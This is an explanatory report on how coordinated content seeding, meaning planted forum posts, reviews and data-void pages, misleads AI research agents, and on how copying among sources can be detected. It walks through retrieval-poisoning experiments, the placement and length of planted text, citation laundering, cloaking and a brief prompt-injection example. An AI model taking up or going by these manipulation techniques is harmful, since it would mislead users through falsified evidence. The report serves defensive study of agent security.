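# Coordinated content seeding against AI research agents: how planted web claims mislead them and how they can be detected

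## How research agents use web pages, and what content seeding is

A research agent is a system, built on a large language model, that plans searches, reads web pages over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer these agents, often under the name "deep research". OpenAI says in its guide to these models that a run can take tens of minutes and draw on hundreds of sources. Google advertises an agent that browses up to hundreds of websites for one request.

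Research agents are appealing because they open more web pages than most people would. But strangers wrote most of those pages, and anyone who can put text on one of them might get it into the agent's report. Content seeding means placing text on web pages so that automated systems will retrieve and repeat it.

### One question, four stages

Suppose a homeowner with old pipes asks an agent which under-sink filter is best at removing lead. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University survey of 34 studies, divides the agent's work on such a question into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. An earlier survey of how these agents work, *Deep Research* (2025), treats everything the agent does on the web as a single stage. Luo and colleagues separate retrieval from evidence integration because fetching a bad page and relying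 on it are different failures.

The agent starts planning with only the homeowner's sentence and no web content. According to OpenAI's guide, one model in ChatGPT asks clarifying questions and rewrites the request as a longer prompt before the research model begins. The documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an optional mode that lets the user review and change the plan first. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that writes a plan, saves it to memory so that it isn't lost when the working text grows too long, and assigns parts of the job to subagents. For the filter question, those parts might be certification standards, laboratory tests, running costs and what owners say.

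The plan then changes as the agent reads. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to an open research search service between June and December 2025. On average, 54% of the words agents newly added to a query had already appeared in text returned earlier in the same session. Agents might have picked some of those words anyway, so the figure doesn't measure influence directly, but it fits Luo and colleagues' account, in which early pages steer later searches.

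When a research agent decides whether to open a web page, it usually has only a sentence or two of the page's text to go on. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models the agent with three possible actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is an extract of about 25 words. A fetch returns the text of one page. OpenAI's web search tool has much the same actions, plus one for finding a passage within a page. Yu and colleagues list "surface-level skimming", in which the agent relies on snippets and never opens the source, among the common failures.

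An agent sometimes has to rely on a snippet because it can't fetch the page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three fetch pages with simple requests that Reddit blocks, so by default they see only the snippet of a Reddit thread.

Even when the agent opens a page, the model may not receive all of its text. STORM joins the text of its pages and truncates the result at 4,000 words. Co-STORM, which runs a dialogue between several simulated experts, truncates at 1,000 words for each turn. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report. A sentence's position on a page can therefore determine whether the model receives it.

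The number of pages varies widely too. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 28.4 distinct URLs per question for STORM, 12.5 for Co-STORM and 5.9 for OmniThink, far below the hundreds that vendors mention. Estimates of the number of searches also differ. Luo and colleagues put it at tens to hundreds per run, while Ning and colleagues found that over 90% of sessions with more than one query had at most ten steps. Both may be right, since Ning and colleagues grouped queries into sessions partly by similarity of meaning, and one run with several sub-questions could be counted as several sessions.

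Some agents hardly search. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran two sizes of the same small open-source agent on about 7,400 questions. The smaller version searched 296 times in total and the larger about 18,400 times. A planted page cannot reach an agent through search when the agent answers from what its model learned in training.

The agent often weighs evidence using notes instead of the original pages. In Anthropic's design, each subagent searches, judges what it finds and passes a condensed version to the lead agent. A note that several owners were happy with a filter may omit that they all posted in the same week. According to Luo and colleagues, most systems let the model judge credibility by its own impression of authority, consistency and freshness. That impression can be poor, and Yu and colleagues describe agents that overlook conflicts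 between sources and rely on whichever source they met early or prominently. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agent consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search) over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped, but gives no figure.

Then the agent writes the report. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent goes through the finished text and finds places in the collected documents to cite. OpenAI's search tool can list every URL the model consulted, which is often more than it cites, so a page can shape the answer without being cited. The homeowner gets a recommendation, several sections of reasoning and perhaps a few dozen links.

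### What the agent takes over from the reader

A homeowner looking for a filter with an ordinary search engine would write the query, scan the results and open two or three. She would notice, for example, that one site sells the filter it recommends, or that a glowing comment comes from an account with no other posts. A research agent writes the queries itself, reads pages she will never open and returns one answer, so only the agent can notice such warning signs.

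In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over a private collection, a program looks up passages in a fixed store, such as a company's manuals, and a language model answers from them. The owner knows the sources in advance, few people can add to them, and a question usually triggers one lookup. Someone who wants to plant a false passage needs write access to the store, whereas anyone can publish somewhere on the open web.

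Web attackers also lack some advantages assumed in much of the research on poisoning RAG systems, where the attacker knows the question and can study the retrieval software. They know the topic at best, because the research agent writes its own queries and keeps rewriting them, and a commercial search engine ranks the results. Luo and colleagues argue that repeated searching dilutes a single planted page among many legitimate ones, but can also amplify that page if the agent reads it early and plans its next searches around it.

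### Seeding and its neighbours

Now add an invented company, Tarnwell, whose filter removes very little lead.

If Tarnwell praises the filter on its own website and buys advertisements, that is ordinary marketing. The claims may be false, but readers can see that they come from Tarnwell.

Suppose Tarnwell next rewrites its product page so that AI systems are more likely to quote it. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or altering web content so that AI answers are more likely to cite or recommend it. In their summary of the work that first formalised GEO, Zhang and colleagues mention authoritative language, quotations and statistics as features that can affect whether a source appears in an answer. Much of this is harmless, and a company with a good filter has good reason to publish its test results in a machine-readable form. Luo and colleagues see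 a continuum from legitimate optimization to manipulation, as there has long been in search engine optimization.

Seeding, as the term is used here, starts when Tarnwell posts its text under someone else's name. For example, an employee poses as a satisfied customer in a forum thread that agents tend to find. The thread is user-generated content, meaning a page that ordinary visitors can write or edit. Zhang and colleagues count Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora as platforms of this kind. Seeding is coordinated when one party puts the same claim on several pages, sites or accounts that seem unrelated, as Tarnwell would do by repeating its claim on a review site and two blogs.

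Content seeding differs from generative engine optimization (GEO) mainly in that it conceals the source of a claim. Neither the agent nor the reader can see that the praise comes from the seller, or that four pages have the same author. The boundary is blurry, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A company could seed a true claim through fake customers, or optimize a false one on its own site.

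In prompt injection, by contrast, Tarnwell would hide a line on a page that instructs any AI system reading it to rank the filter first. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys text it was only supposed to read. Developers can at least try to prevent this by keeping instructions and data apart. A seeded forum comment contains no instruction, only a claim about filters, and drawing conclusions from such claims is the agent's job. Luo and colleagues conclude that defences built on separating instructions from data don't help against seeding, and that the problem is closer to one of judging evidence.

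Training data poisoning targets the model itself. To do this, Tarnwell would place text where AI developers collect material to train future models, in the hope that a later model would recommend the filter without searching the web. This would have no effect until a new model was released, and the model's answer might not cite a source. Seeding takes effect as soon as a search engine returns the page, and it stops working when the page disappears or drops out of the results. One page could serve both purposes if a developer's crawler collected it.

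### What attackers can do

Luo and colleagues sort attackers by capability, with labels from C0 to C6. C0 means there is no attacker and covers failures such as references the model made up.

At C1 the attacker publishes their own pages. Tarnwell might set up a site that passes for an independent testing laboratory. Tarnwell doesn't know what users will ask and can't control the ranking, so the site may never come up in a search. At C2 the attacker edits pages that already rank, such as a forum thread, a question-and-answer page or an encyclopedia entry, and benefits from their existing position and reputation. At C3 the attacker inserts entries directly into the search results, whether or not the pages would have ranked. This can be done through an advertising slot, a compromised service between the agent and the search engine, or a malicious search tool.

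The other levels concern different problems. C4 is a user who submits harmful requests, C5 is an observer who watches the agent's queries or network traffic, and C6 is someone who controls part of the supply chain, such as the search interface or the crawler. Luo and colleagues rank the levels from weakest to strongest, which seems a little loose, since it is hard to see why watching traffic should count as more power than inserting results. A higher level also does not guarantee a more effective attack for the resources it takes. Luo and colleagues read the Cornell Tech experiments of Zhang and colleagues as evidence that one edit to a page agents already retrieve works better than many new pages.

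The rest of this report covers the first two capabilities, publishing and editing. Both require only an account or a cheap domain, without a break-in or help from a search company. Of the 34 studies in the survey, 23 assume an attacker who publishes pages, and only three assume one who edits existing pages.

Inserting a page directly into search results is still a useful experimental shortcut. In one benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, the experimenters add a single unreliable website to real search results and observe how agents respond. Such a test can show how an agent treats a planted page once it has one, but not how often a search engine would have delivered the page.

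### What a citation proves

The homeowner can open the link beside the recommendation to check whether the page exists and says what the report attributes to it. But she can't tell from the citation whether the page is right.

Reports can also fail the easier check of whether the cited pages support their claims. Luo and colleagues cite measurements from 2023 in which citations fully supported only about half the sentences produced by generative search engines, though these measurements predate the current research agents. Better citation would not prevent seeding, because a planted claim passes a citation check when the cited page contains it. Matching a source is easily confused with being true. Under "factual accuracy" in Anthropic's published criteria for grading its research reports, the grader checks whether claims match sources, though a separate criterion covers the quality of those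 sources.

Luo and colleagues call the result citation laundering. The planted sentence appears in a report among dozens of sound references, which make it look more reliable than it is, and few readers will check its source. Even those who follow the link can find a harmless page, because a website can often recognise an agent's requests and serve it different text from what it shows to people, which is called cloaking. None of the 34 studies in the survey examines cloaking aimed specifically at research agents.

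Several citations for the same claim make it more trustworthy only if the sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not come from a common origin. In Tarnwell's case, the forum thread, the review and the two blogs agree because one company wrote them all.

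## How planted text reaches a research agent

Tarnwell's forum post can affect the homeowner's report only if her agent finds it. Although the agent writes its own searches and may word them differently each time, different searches on one topic often return the same few pages, and strangers can edit some of those pages.

### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues measure this with a quantity called recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. For a page u and a set of n questions,

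ρ(u) = (1/n) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Here R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. Each term in the sum is 1 if u is in that set and 0 if it isn't. If an agent retrieves one thread for six of ten questions about lead filters, the thread has a recurrence of 0.6. Recurrence doesn't measure how high the page ranks or whether the agent relies on it.

The Cornell Tech group ran 176 questions in 11 topics through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling Comcast's internet service, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrencies and supplements for building muscle. User-generated pages made up 16.7% of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. For every system, more than half of these pages were on Reddit.

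STORM found 163 user-generated pages, each of which it retrieved for at least two questions in the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. Each system had at least one such page in 10 or more of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Comcast and one on weight-loss supplements, where Zhang and colleagues suspect that sources such as health authorities dominate the results.

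Of the 181 pages that recurred for STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred for both, so an edit to one of those 37 could reach users of either system. However, all three systems search Google through the same commercial service, and an agent with a different search index might share fewer pages with them.

These figures probably overstate how often real questions lead to the same pages. The researchers chose topics where forum advice is prominent and manipulation could be profitable. They then had a language model write ten rephrasings of each of 16 starting questions, so most questions within a topic are paraphrases of each other. Questions from two homeowners with different worries about filters would probably have fewer pages in common.

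### Planting text without touching the web

Zhang and colleagues tested what an edit to a recurring page would do by putting a program between each agent and its search service. When a search returned a page they had chosen, the program added to the result a short text promoting a fictitious product or service. The agent saw the text only if its own search returned that page. The researchers call the attack WARP, short for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning.

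In the main experiment, the added text was about 13 words, roughly half the length of an ordinary snippet. The researchers added it to the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often for the topic, to the top three such pages, or to every page in one subforum, such as a subreddit. Exposure is the share of runs in which the agent received the planted text.

| System and pages altered | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
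|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM, three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM, subforum | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM, one page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM, three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM, subforum | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink, one page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink, three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink, subforum | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

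According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38 to 51% of reports after an edit to one page. In the results, those figures are the mention rates for only the runs in which the agent was exposed to the text. The range across all runs is 22 to 37%, which is consistent with the 20 to 40% success rates that co-author Hal Triedman described to Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, for topics where user-generated sites feature prominently on Google.

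Even that range is slightly high. STORM's percentages for each topic correspond to 53 mentions in 143 runs. The full set was 176, but this total leaves out the 33 supplement questions, for which the agent never received the text. Counting those as failures lowers STORM's mention rate for one page from 37.1% to about 30%.

### Getting seen and getting repeated

No report mentioned a fictitious product unless the agent had received the planted text. The mention rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

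P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

For Co-STORM with one altered page, 60.6% of runs exposed the agent to the planted text and 50.6% of those ended in a mention, for an overall rate of 30.7%. The published figures correspond to 127 runs, with 77 exposures and 39 mentions. The attack failed 50 times because the agent never saw the text and 38 times after the agent had seen it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. This is clearly right for citations, since Co-STORM cited the altered page in every run that returned it. These figures alone don't settle whether it is also right for mentions, because about half the exposed reports left out the product.

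A second experiment provides better evidence. After moderators of supplement forums reported spam of this kind, the researchers collected 460 questions from people deciding whether to take compounds with little evidence behind them. They put the questions to Co-STORM and used planted text to try to make it recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%).

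Among exposed runs, the mention rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, but exposure had fallen by about two thirds. If exposure had stayed at 60.6%, the overall mention rate would have been about 28%. These questions came from many people with different worries, so fewer of them led to the same page. An attacker would probably gain more from finding a page that agents retrieve often than from polishing the planted text.

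Altering more pages makes an agent more likely to encounter the planted claim and more likely to mention it after encountering it. When three pages were altered instead of one, Co-STORM's exposure rose by 5.5 points, and its rate of mentioning the claim once exposed rose by 11.3 points. Perhaps some runs returned several altered pages, and the agreement between them made the claim more persuasive.

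### Why some agents and topics were easier

Co-STORM adds every snippet it receives to its store of evidence, which explains why it cited the altered pages in 100% of exposed runs. STORM simulates three experts who each search over three rounds, and an expert may ignore what a snippet says. STORM cited the altered pages in 73 to 81% of exposed runs. OmniThink keeps only the best-matching pieces of text for each section, so some planted text never reaches the model that writes the report. OmniThink cited the altered pages in 46 to 67% of exposed runs.

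OmniThink's filter selects for relevance, and a planted sentence can easily be relevant. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says that a text of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the query. The experiments didn't vary that resemblance separately, so they don't measure its effect. It may help explain why OmniThink's exposure was highest but its mention rate lowest for whole subforums, since other threads in a subforum may match the report's sections less closely.

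The type of product also affected how often planted text reached the final report. Among exposed runs, a fake roadside assistance company appeared in all of STORM's reports, 67% of Co-STORM's and 45% of OmniThink's. A fake cryptocurrency appeared in 0%, 30% and 22%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an unknown roadside service blends into a discussion of local alternatives, while the model is more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. That is plausible, since models are trained on far more text about the major coins than about towing companies in Minneapolis. But scepticism may not fully explain the difference. STORM cited the altered page in only 29% of its exposed cryptocurrency runs, so the planted text had often dropped out before the model wrote anything.

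The vacuum cleaner questions were also hard to exploit, with mention rates of 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM among exposed runs. When a user asks which of two models is better, the answer has little room for a third. All of these samples are small, though, and STORM's 29% for cryptocurrency is only two runs out of seven.

### Snippets, full pages and length

The researchers varied the length of the planted text on the Comcast topic. When the text was eight words long, Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run but mentioned the fictitious service in only 15% of them. At about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned the service in every exposed run and STORM did so in 89%. Longer texts did not increase either rate. OmniThink's rate varied between 25% and 50% with no clear trend.

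These percentages are noisy. With 13 words, Co-STORM's mention rate among exposed runs was 72% in this test, but 41% on the same topic in the main experiment. Small changes in wording, or chance, can apparently shift the result for a single topic by about 30 points.

The snippet experiments also assume that the planted text will appear in the search snippet, which an attacker can't count on. The search engine chooses the snippet and may well leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. WARP's program added the planted words to the snippet directly.

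Zhang and colleagues also tested full pages by adding about 130 words to the end of archived Reddit threads. The threads were typically about 1,000 words long, and the planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. With three altered pages, Co-STORM mentioned the product in 52.5% of exposed runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Over all runs, exposed or not, the rates were 19%, 31% and 18%, respectively. The exposed-run rates were 9 to 12 points lower than the snippet results for three pages, so the rest of the thread dilutes planted text but offers limited protection. The paper compares them with the snippet results for one page, which makes the drop look small.

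Zhang and colleagues regard the end of the thread as the worst place for the attacker, because agents that truncate pages cut off the end. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, suggests that position and timing can matter a lot. Of the comments the tool selected, 92% were direct replies to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. The typical selected comment had a higher score than about 91% of the comments in its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the post, against 5.9 hours for the rest. Reddit Answers isn't a research agent, and its makers can see votes that a snippet may not show. A system like that would rarely select a late comment with no votes.

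### What the simulation leaves out

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. A stronger model might be less likely to recommend an unfamiliar brand, or might search for it by name first. In these experiments, such a search would have found nothing because the product existed only in the planted text. A real attacker could have prepared a website and some reviews, so it is unclear whether a newer model would weaken the attack or just change how much preparation it takes.

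The simulation also has no moderators. On the live web, a planted comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it and an agent to retrieve it. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been detecting manipulated content and inauthentic accounts for 20 years, but Zhang told the outlet that moderators would struggle to distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one. The study didn't measure how long planted comments stay up.

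Finally, the measurements come from one period, and a page that recurs in search results today may drop out next month. Attackers could keep checking, however, since Triedman puts the cost at about two cents per run and a couple of hundred dollars for a large survey of questions.

### What commercial systems cite

An agent that ignores user-generated sites would escape this attack, as the researchers confirmed by testing a block on them, but it would also miss what real customers report. Some commercial systems already seem close to doing this. Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to Google's and OpenAI's research agents without planting anything. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a topic, and it cited one video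 about cancelling Comcast's service 19 times.

These shares do not measure how vulnerable the agents are. Outsiders can see what the commercial agents cite but not everything they retrieve. OpenAI's agent may rarely find user-generated pages, may discard them, or may read them and cite something else. Gemini's 12.1% share means that planted text could reach it, but does not measure how often it would repeat a false claim. Testing this directly would have required publishing false claims on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical.

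OpenAI's low figure has some independent support. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* put 1,000 advice questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, with web search available. Only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit, and requiring the models to search hardly changed the share.

However, an industry analysis of more than four billion citations, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. The consumer products may search differently from the programming interface, or the questions may have been different.

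For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search products in March 2026. Reddit was the most cited domain in Google's AI search and in Grok, xAI's assistant. Wikipedia was the most cited in ChatGPT, with 3.2% of citations. Some products depended heavily on a few sites. The 20 most cited domains received 70.8% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin, compared with 20.5% in DeepSeek.

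Google's AI Overviews draw on user-generated pages less than its ordinary search results do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that unvetted user-generated pages made up 25.9% of AI Overview references and 54.4% of first-page results for shopping queries, and 13.4% and 49.4% for business and finance queries. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that social media and independent creators supplied 16.4% of citations in Chinese-language AI search. The two studies define user-generated content differently, so a higher percentage in one doesn't show that the product it covers is easier to mislead.

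### How hard it is to get onto a cited site

The share of user-generated pages is only a rough guide to how easily someone could alter an agent's sources. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) tried to grade the difficulty directly. Their "content-injection barrier" is how hard it is to publish something with a particular publisher's authority. They rate it low for social platforms and personal sites, medium for news media and companies, and high for universities and governments. Political parties' own websites form separate categories.

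The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 280 questions about party positions in Japan and the United States, five times each, on 4 September 2025. Two language models then classified the publisher of each citation from its web address and domain registration, and the researchers decided the cases where the two classifications differed. Low-barrier sources made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American politics and 19.9% on Japanese politics, compared with 7.2% of GPT-5's citations on Japanese politics. The general figure of approximately 30% in the paper's summary is Gemini's figure for American politics.

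In Japan, about 60% of the citations in answers about a party came from that party's own websites, compared with 27 to 44% in the United States. Mochizuki and colleagues recommend that parties publish their position on every topic, which makes the engine less likely to cite other sources.

They also compared the sentences in each answer with those in its sources. Low-barrier sources tended to resemble the answers less closely than official ones did. A seeded source can still influence an answer when the similarity score is low, because the agent can take a product's name from a forum thread and word everything else differently.

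Liu and colleagues tested the barriers to publishing by trying to register three accounts on each of 22 platforms whose domains AI search products often cite, and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Both registration and posting had low or medium barriers on 15 platforms, and on 18 the review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms. Joining takes only an email address, but communities require a record of well-received contributions and are strict about deleting posts. This matters for WARP because most of the recurring pages an attacker might target are on Reddit.

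Research agents don't necessarily search the sites where it is easy to publish. Liu and colleagues wrote matched articles on five little-discussed topics and placed one of each pair on a platform that AI search products often cite and the other on one they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in all five pairs. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before any product picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. The researchers warn against using these counts to calculate how many posts on one platform equal one post on another, because topics and indexing times differed. Still, like WARP's supplement experiment, the result suggests that the main obstacle is getting agents to encounter the planted text.

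### Data voids

A new page has a much better chance of ranking well in search results when few other pages cover the same topic. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that return few or no results (Golebiewski and boyd, *Data Voids*). In their example, many more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and there is far more to read about basketball. In a data void, one or two new pages can dominate the results.

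*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways, taken from earlier work, that manipulators create or exploit gaps in reliable search results. They can publish in the first hours after a news event, before reliable reports exist. They can coin a term and encourage people to search for it. They can write new pages about an old term that reliable authors have stopped using but people still search for. They can exploit differences between the search results for two phrases that describe the same subject. They can also answer loaded questions that reputable sites don't address.

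The researchers constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each on the live web, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a citation. The rate was 42.3% for pages on more visible sites, meaning older domains or new ones that the researchers had submitted to search engines. Only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly, but neither tone nor product had a large effect.

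The 31% applies to people who already ask about the planted term. Guerra and colleagues assume that something else, such as a post in a parents' forum, has made them curious. They tested ordinary assistants with web search rather than research agents, and they counted a page as a success even if the response only listed its link.

AI search products seem less likely to cite a new page when its topic already has coverage. Liu and colleagues found that once an AI search product had cited one of their pages, it cited their pages in 62.9% of later responses about a concept they had made up, but in only 18.8% of those about an opinion topic that others had already discussed. The kind of question asked also differed between the two topics, so prior coverage may not explain the whole gap.

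A research agent might enter a data void without prompting from its user. The homeowner asks only about lead filters, a topic with plenty of reliable material. If her agent reads Tarnwell's name in a popular thread, it may well search for the company next, since agents often reuse words they have just read. Hardly anyone else has written about the company, so that search would return mostly Tarnwell's own pages.

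## Why repeated claims are not independent evidence

Tarnwell's forum post, review and two blogs all praise the same filter. A fifth page repeats their praise, so the homeowner's agent has five sources that agree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives very different results depending on where the five pages came from.

Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance that an unknown filter removes lead as well as its maker claims, which is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a favourable report is three times as likely to appear if the filter works as if it doesn't. This factor of three is the report's likelihood ratio (LR), and each new report multiplies the odds by its own ratio, given the reports already read:

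posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

If five homeowners each bought the filter and tested their own water, the odds that it works become 3⁵ = 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. If one homeowner tested it and four websites copied her report, the copies would appear whether or not the filter works. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 99, or about 3%.

Even 3% is too high for Tarnwell's pages. A seller praises its own product whether or not it works, so the first page also has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 1%.

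The agent usually doesn't know which of these cases it faces, but even a small suspicion of copying should greatly lower its confidence in the claim. Suppose an honest tester approves of a working filter 60% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, which keeps the ratio at three. If there is a 10% chance that all five reports come from one tester, the probability that the filter works drops from 71% to about 6%. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers it to 27%. Copying is the more likely explanation for unanimous praise of a useless filter, even when copying is rare, because five independent testers would all approve of such a filter only about three times in 10,000, while one tester with four copiers would do so one time in five.

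### Partly dependent sources

Many sources fall between these extremes. Ten reviewers may each buy and test a filter but all use the same unreliable brand of test kit, so that their measurements tend to err in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers, the effective number of sources is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten reviewers and ρ = 0.8, the effective number is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more reviewers would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. With ρ = 0.1, the same ten reviewers would be equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones.

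The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and n_eff is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance. Because ρ is the correlation between errors, it can be low even when sources usually agree, as two good laboratories do because both are usually right.

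*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler and points out that it assumes normally distributed errors. Yes-or-no reports need slightly different weights. For reports that are each right 65% of the time, Shao and colleagues calculate that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent reports when the correlation is 0.3, and 1.3 when it is 0.6. The formula gives 1.9 and 1.4, so it is a fair approximation.

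The formula also assumes that errors are accidental. When one company writes every page, ρ is 1 and the effective number of sources is 1, but the formula doesn't measure whether that source is honest.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

An agent can sometimes detect copying by comparing what sources claim. The idea comes from truth discovery, a branch of database research that tries to find the correct value when sources disagree. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) criticized earlier work on combining data for often assuming that sources were independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava addressed the problem the same year in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that shared false values are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones, because accurate sources share many true values without copying, but independent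 sources rarely make the same mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how much stronger shared errors are than shared true values as evidence of copying. Suppose two websites list the replacement interval for each of several hundred filters. Each site is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of ten wrong values. If the sites work independently, both will give the true value for 64% of filters and the same wrong value for only 0.4%. If one site instead copies 80% of its entries from the other and researches the rest, both will give the true value for about 77% of filters and the same wrong value for about 16%.

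Each shared truth therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 77/64, or 1.2. Each shared error multiplies them by 16/0.4, or about 40, and each disagreement divides them by five. If the odds of copying start at 1 to 99, ten shared truths raise the probability only to 6%. One shared error raises it to 29%, and two raise it to 94%.

This calculation requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what truth discovery is meant to find out. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), the methods therefore estimate the true values and identify likely copiers together. A program guesses the true values, looks for sources that share false ones, gives the suspected copiers less weight, and estimates the true values again, repeating these steps until the results settle. However, if copiers outnumber honest sources at the start, the program may accept their shared errors as true.

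Such a program would find almost no evidence of copying in Tarnwell's campaign, because the forum post, the review and the blogs share a single claim about a single filter and may have no other subject in common. Even in the example above, one shared error is not enough to make copying likely. An agent that already knew the claim was false would not need to detect copying. The program would have more evidence if an operator ran several fake review sites that each covered hundreds of products, because the sites might repeat many of the same mistakes.

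Copying from an accurate source also escapes detection, because it leaves few shared errors. Common misconceptions, by contrast, can make independent sites look like copies. If nearly everyone who gets an interval wrong gives the same outdated figure, independent sites will often make the same error, and the factor of 40 falls to about four. The survey adds that several sources may copy from one original or from each other in a chain, and that these patterns are harder to reconstruct than direct copying between two sources.

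*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves that no fixed procedure can always recover the origins of a set of texts if the same words could have come from different origins. For example, five short, enthusiastic comments could come from five customers or from one employee. Telling these cases apart may require information outside the text, such as account histories or posting times.

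### The same mistake among people

Journalists use the term circular reporting for a claim that seems to have several sources but has only one. Wikipedia and the press can produce it unintentionally. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers later used the name, and a Wikipedia editor cited one of them as the source for it. The journalists had consulted a reference work and the editor had cited a newspaper, both of which normally count as checking. Anyone who looked up the name afterwards would have found two sources that agreed, though both traced back to the student's edit.

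Copying is also routine in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. In 150 matched pairs they examined, the most common explanations were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and papers with the same owner (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages, but removing repeated boilerplate left the overall share at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, since the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and often included an article without its copies.

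The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia were deliberate. From 2012 to 2022, a pseudonymous editor, Zhemao, wrote more than 200 connected articles on medieval Russian history and invented much of their content. She read Russian sources through machine translation and made up details to fill the gaps. She then wrote more articles to support these inventions, so a reader who doubted one article could follow a link to another that agreed with it. She also posed as a scholar of Russian history and used extra accounts.

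In 2022 the Chinese novelist Yifan became suspicious while reading about a fictitious silver mine at Kashin. He asked Russian speakers to check the references, and they found that some of the cited books or pages did not exist. Reading more of Chinese Wikipedia might only have reassured him, because Zhemao had written the related articles too. An agent that checks Tarnwell's claim by searching for more pages about Tarnwell has much the same problem.

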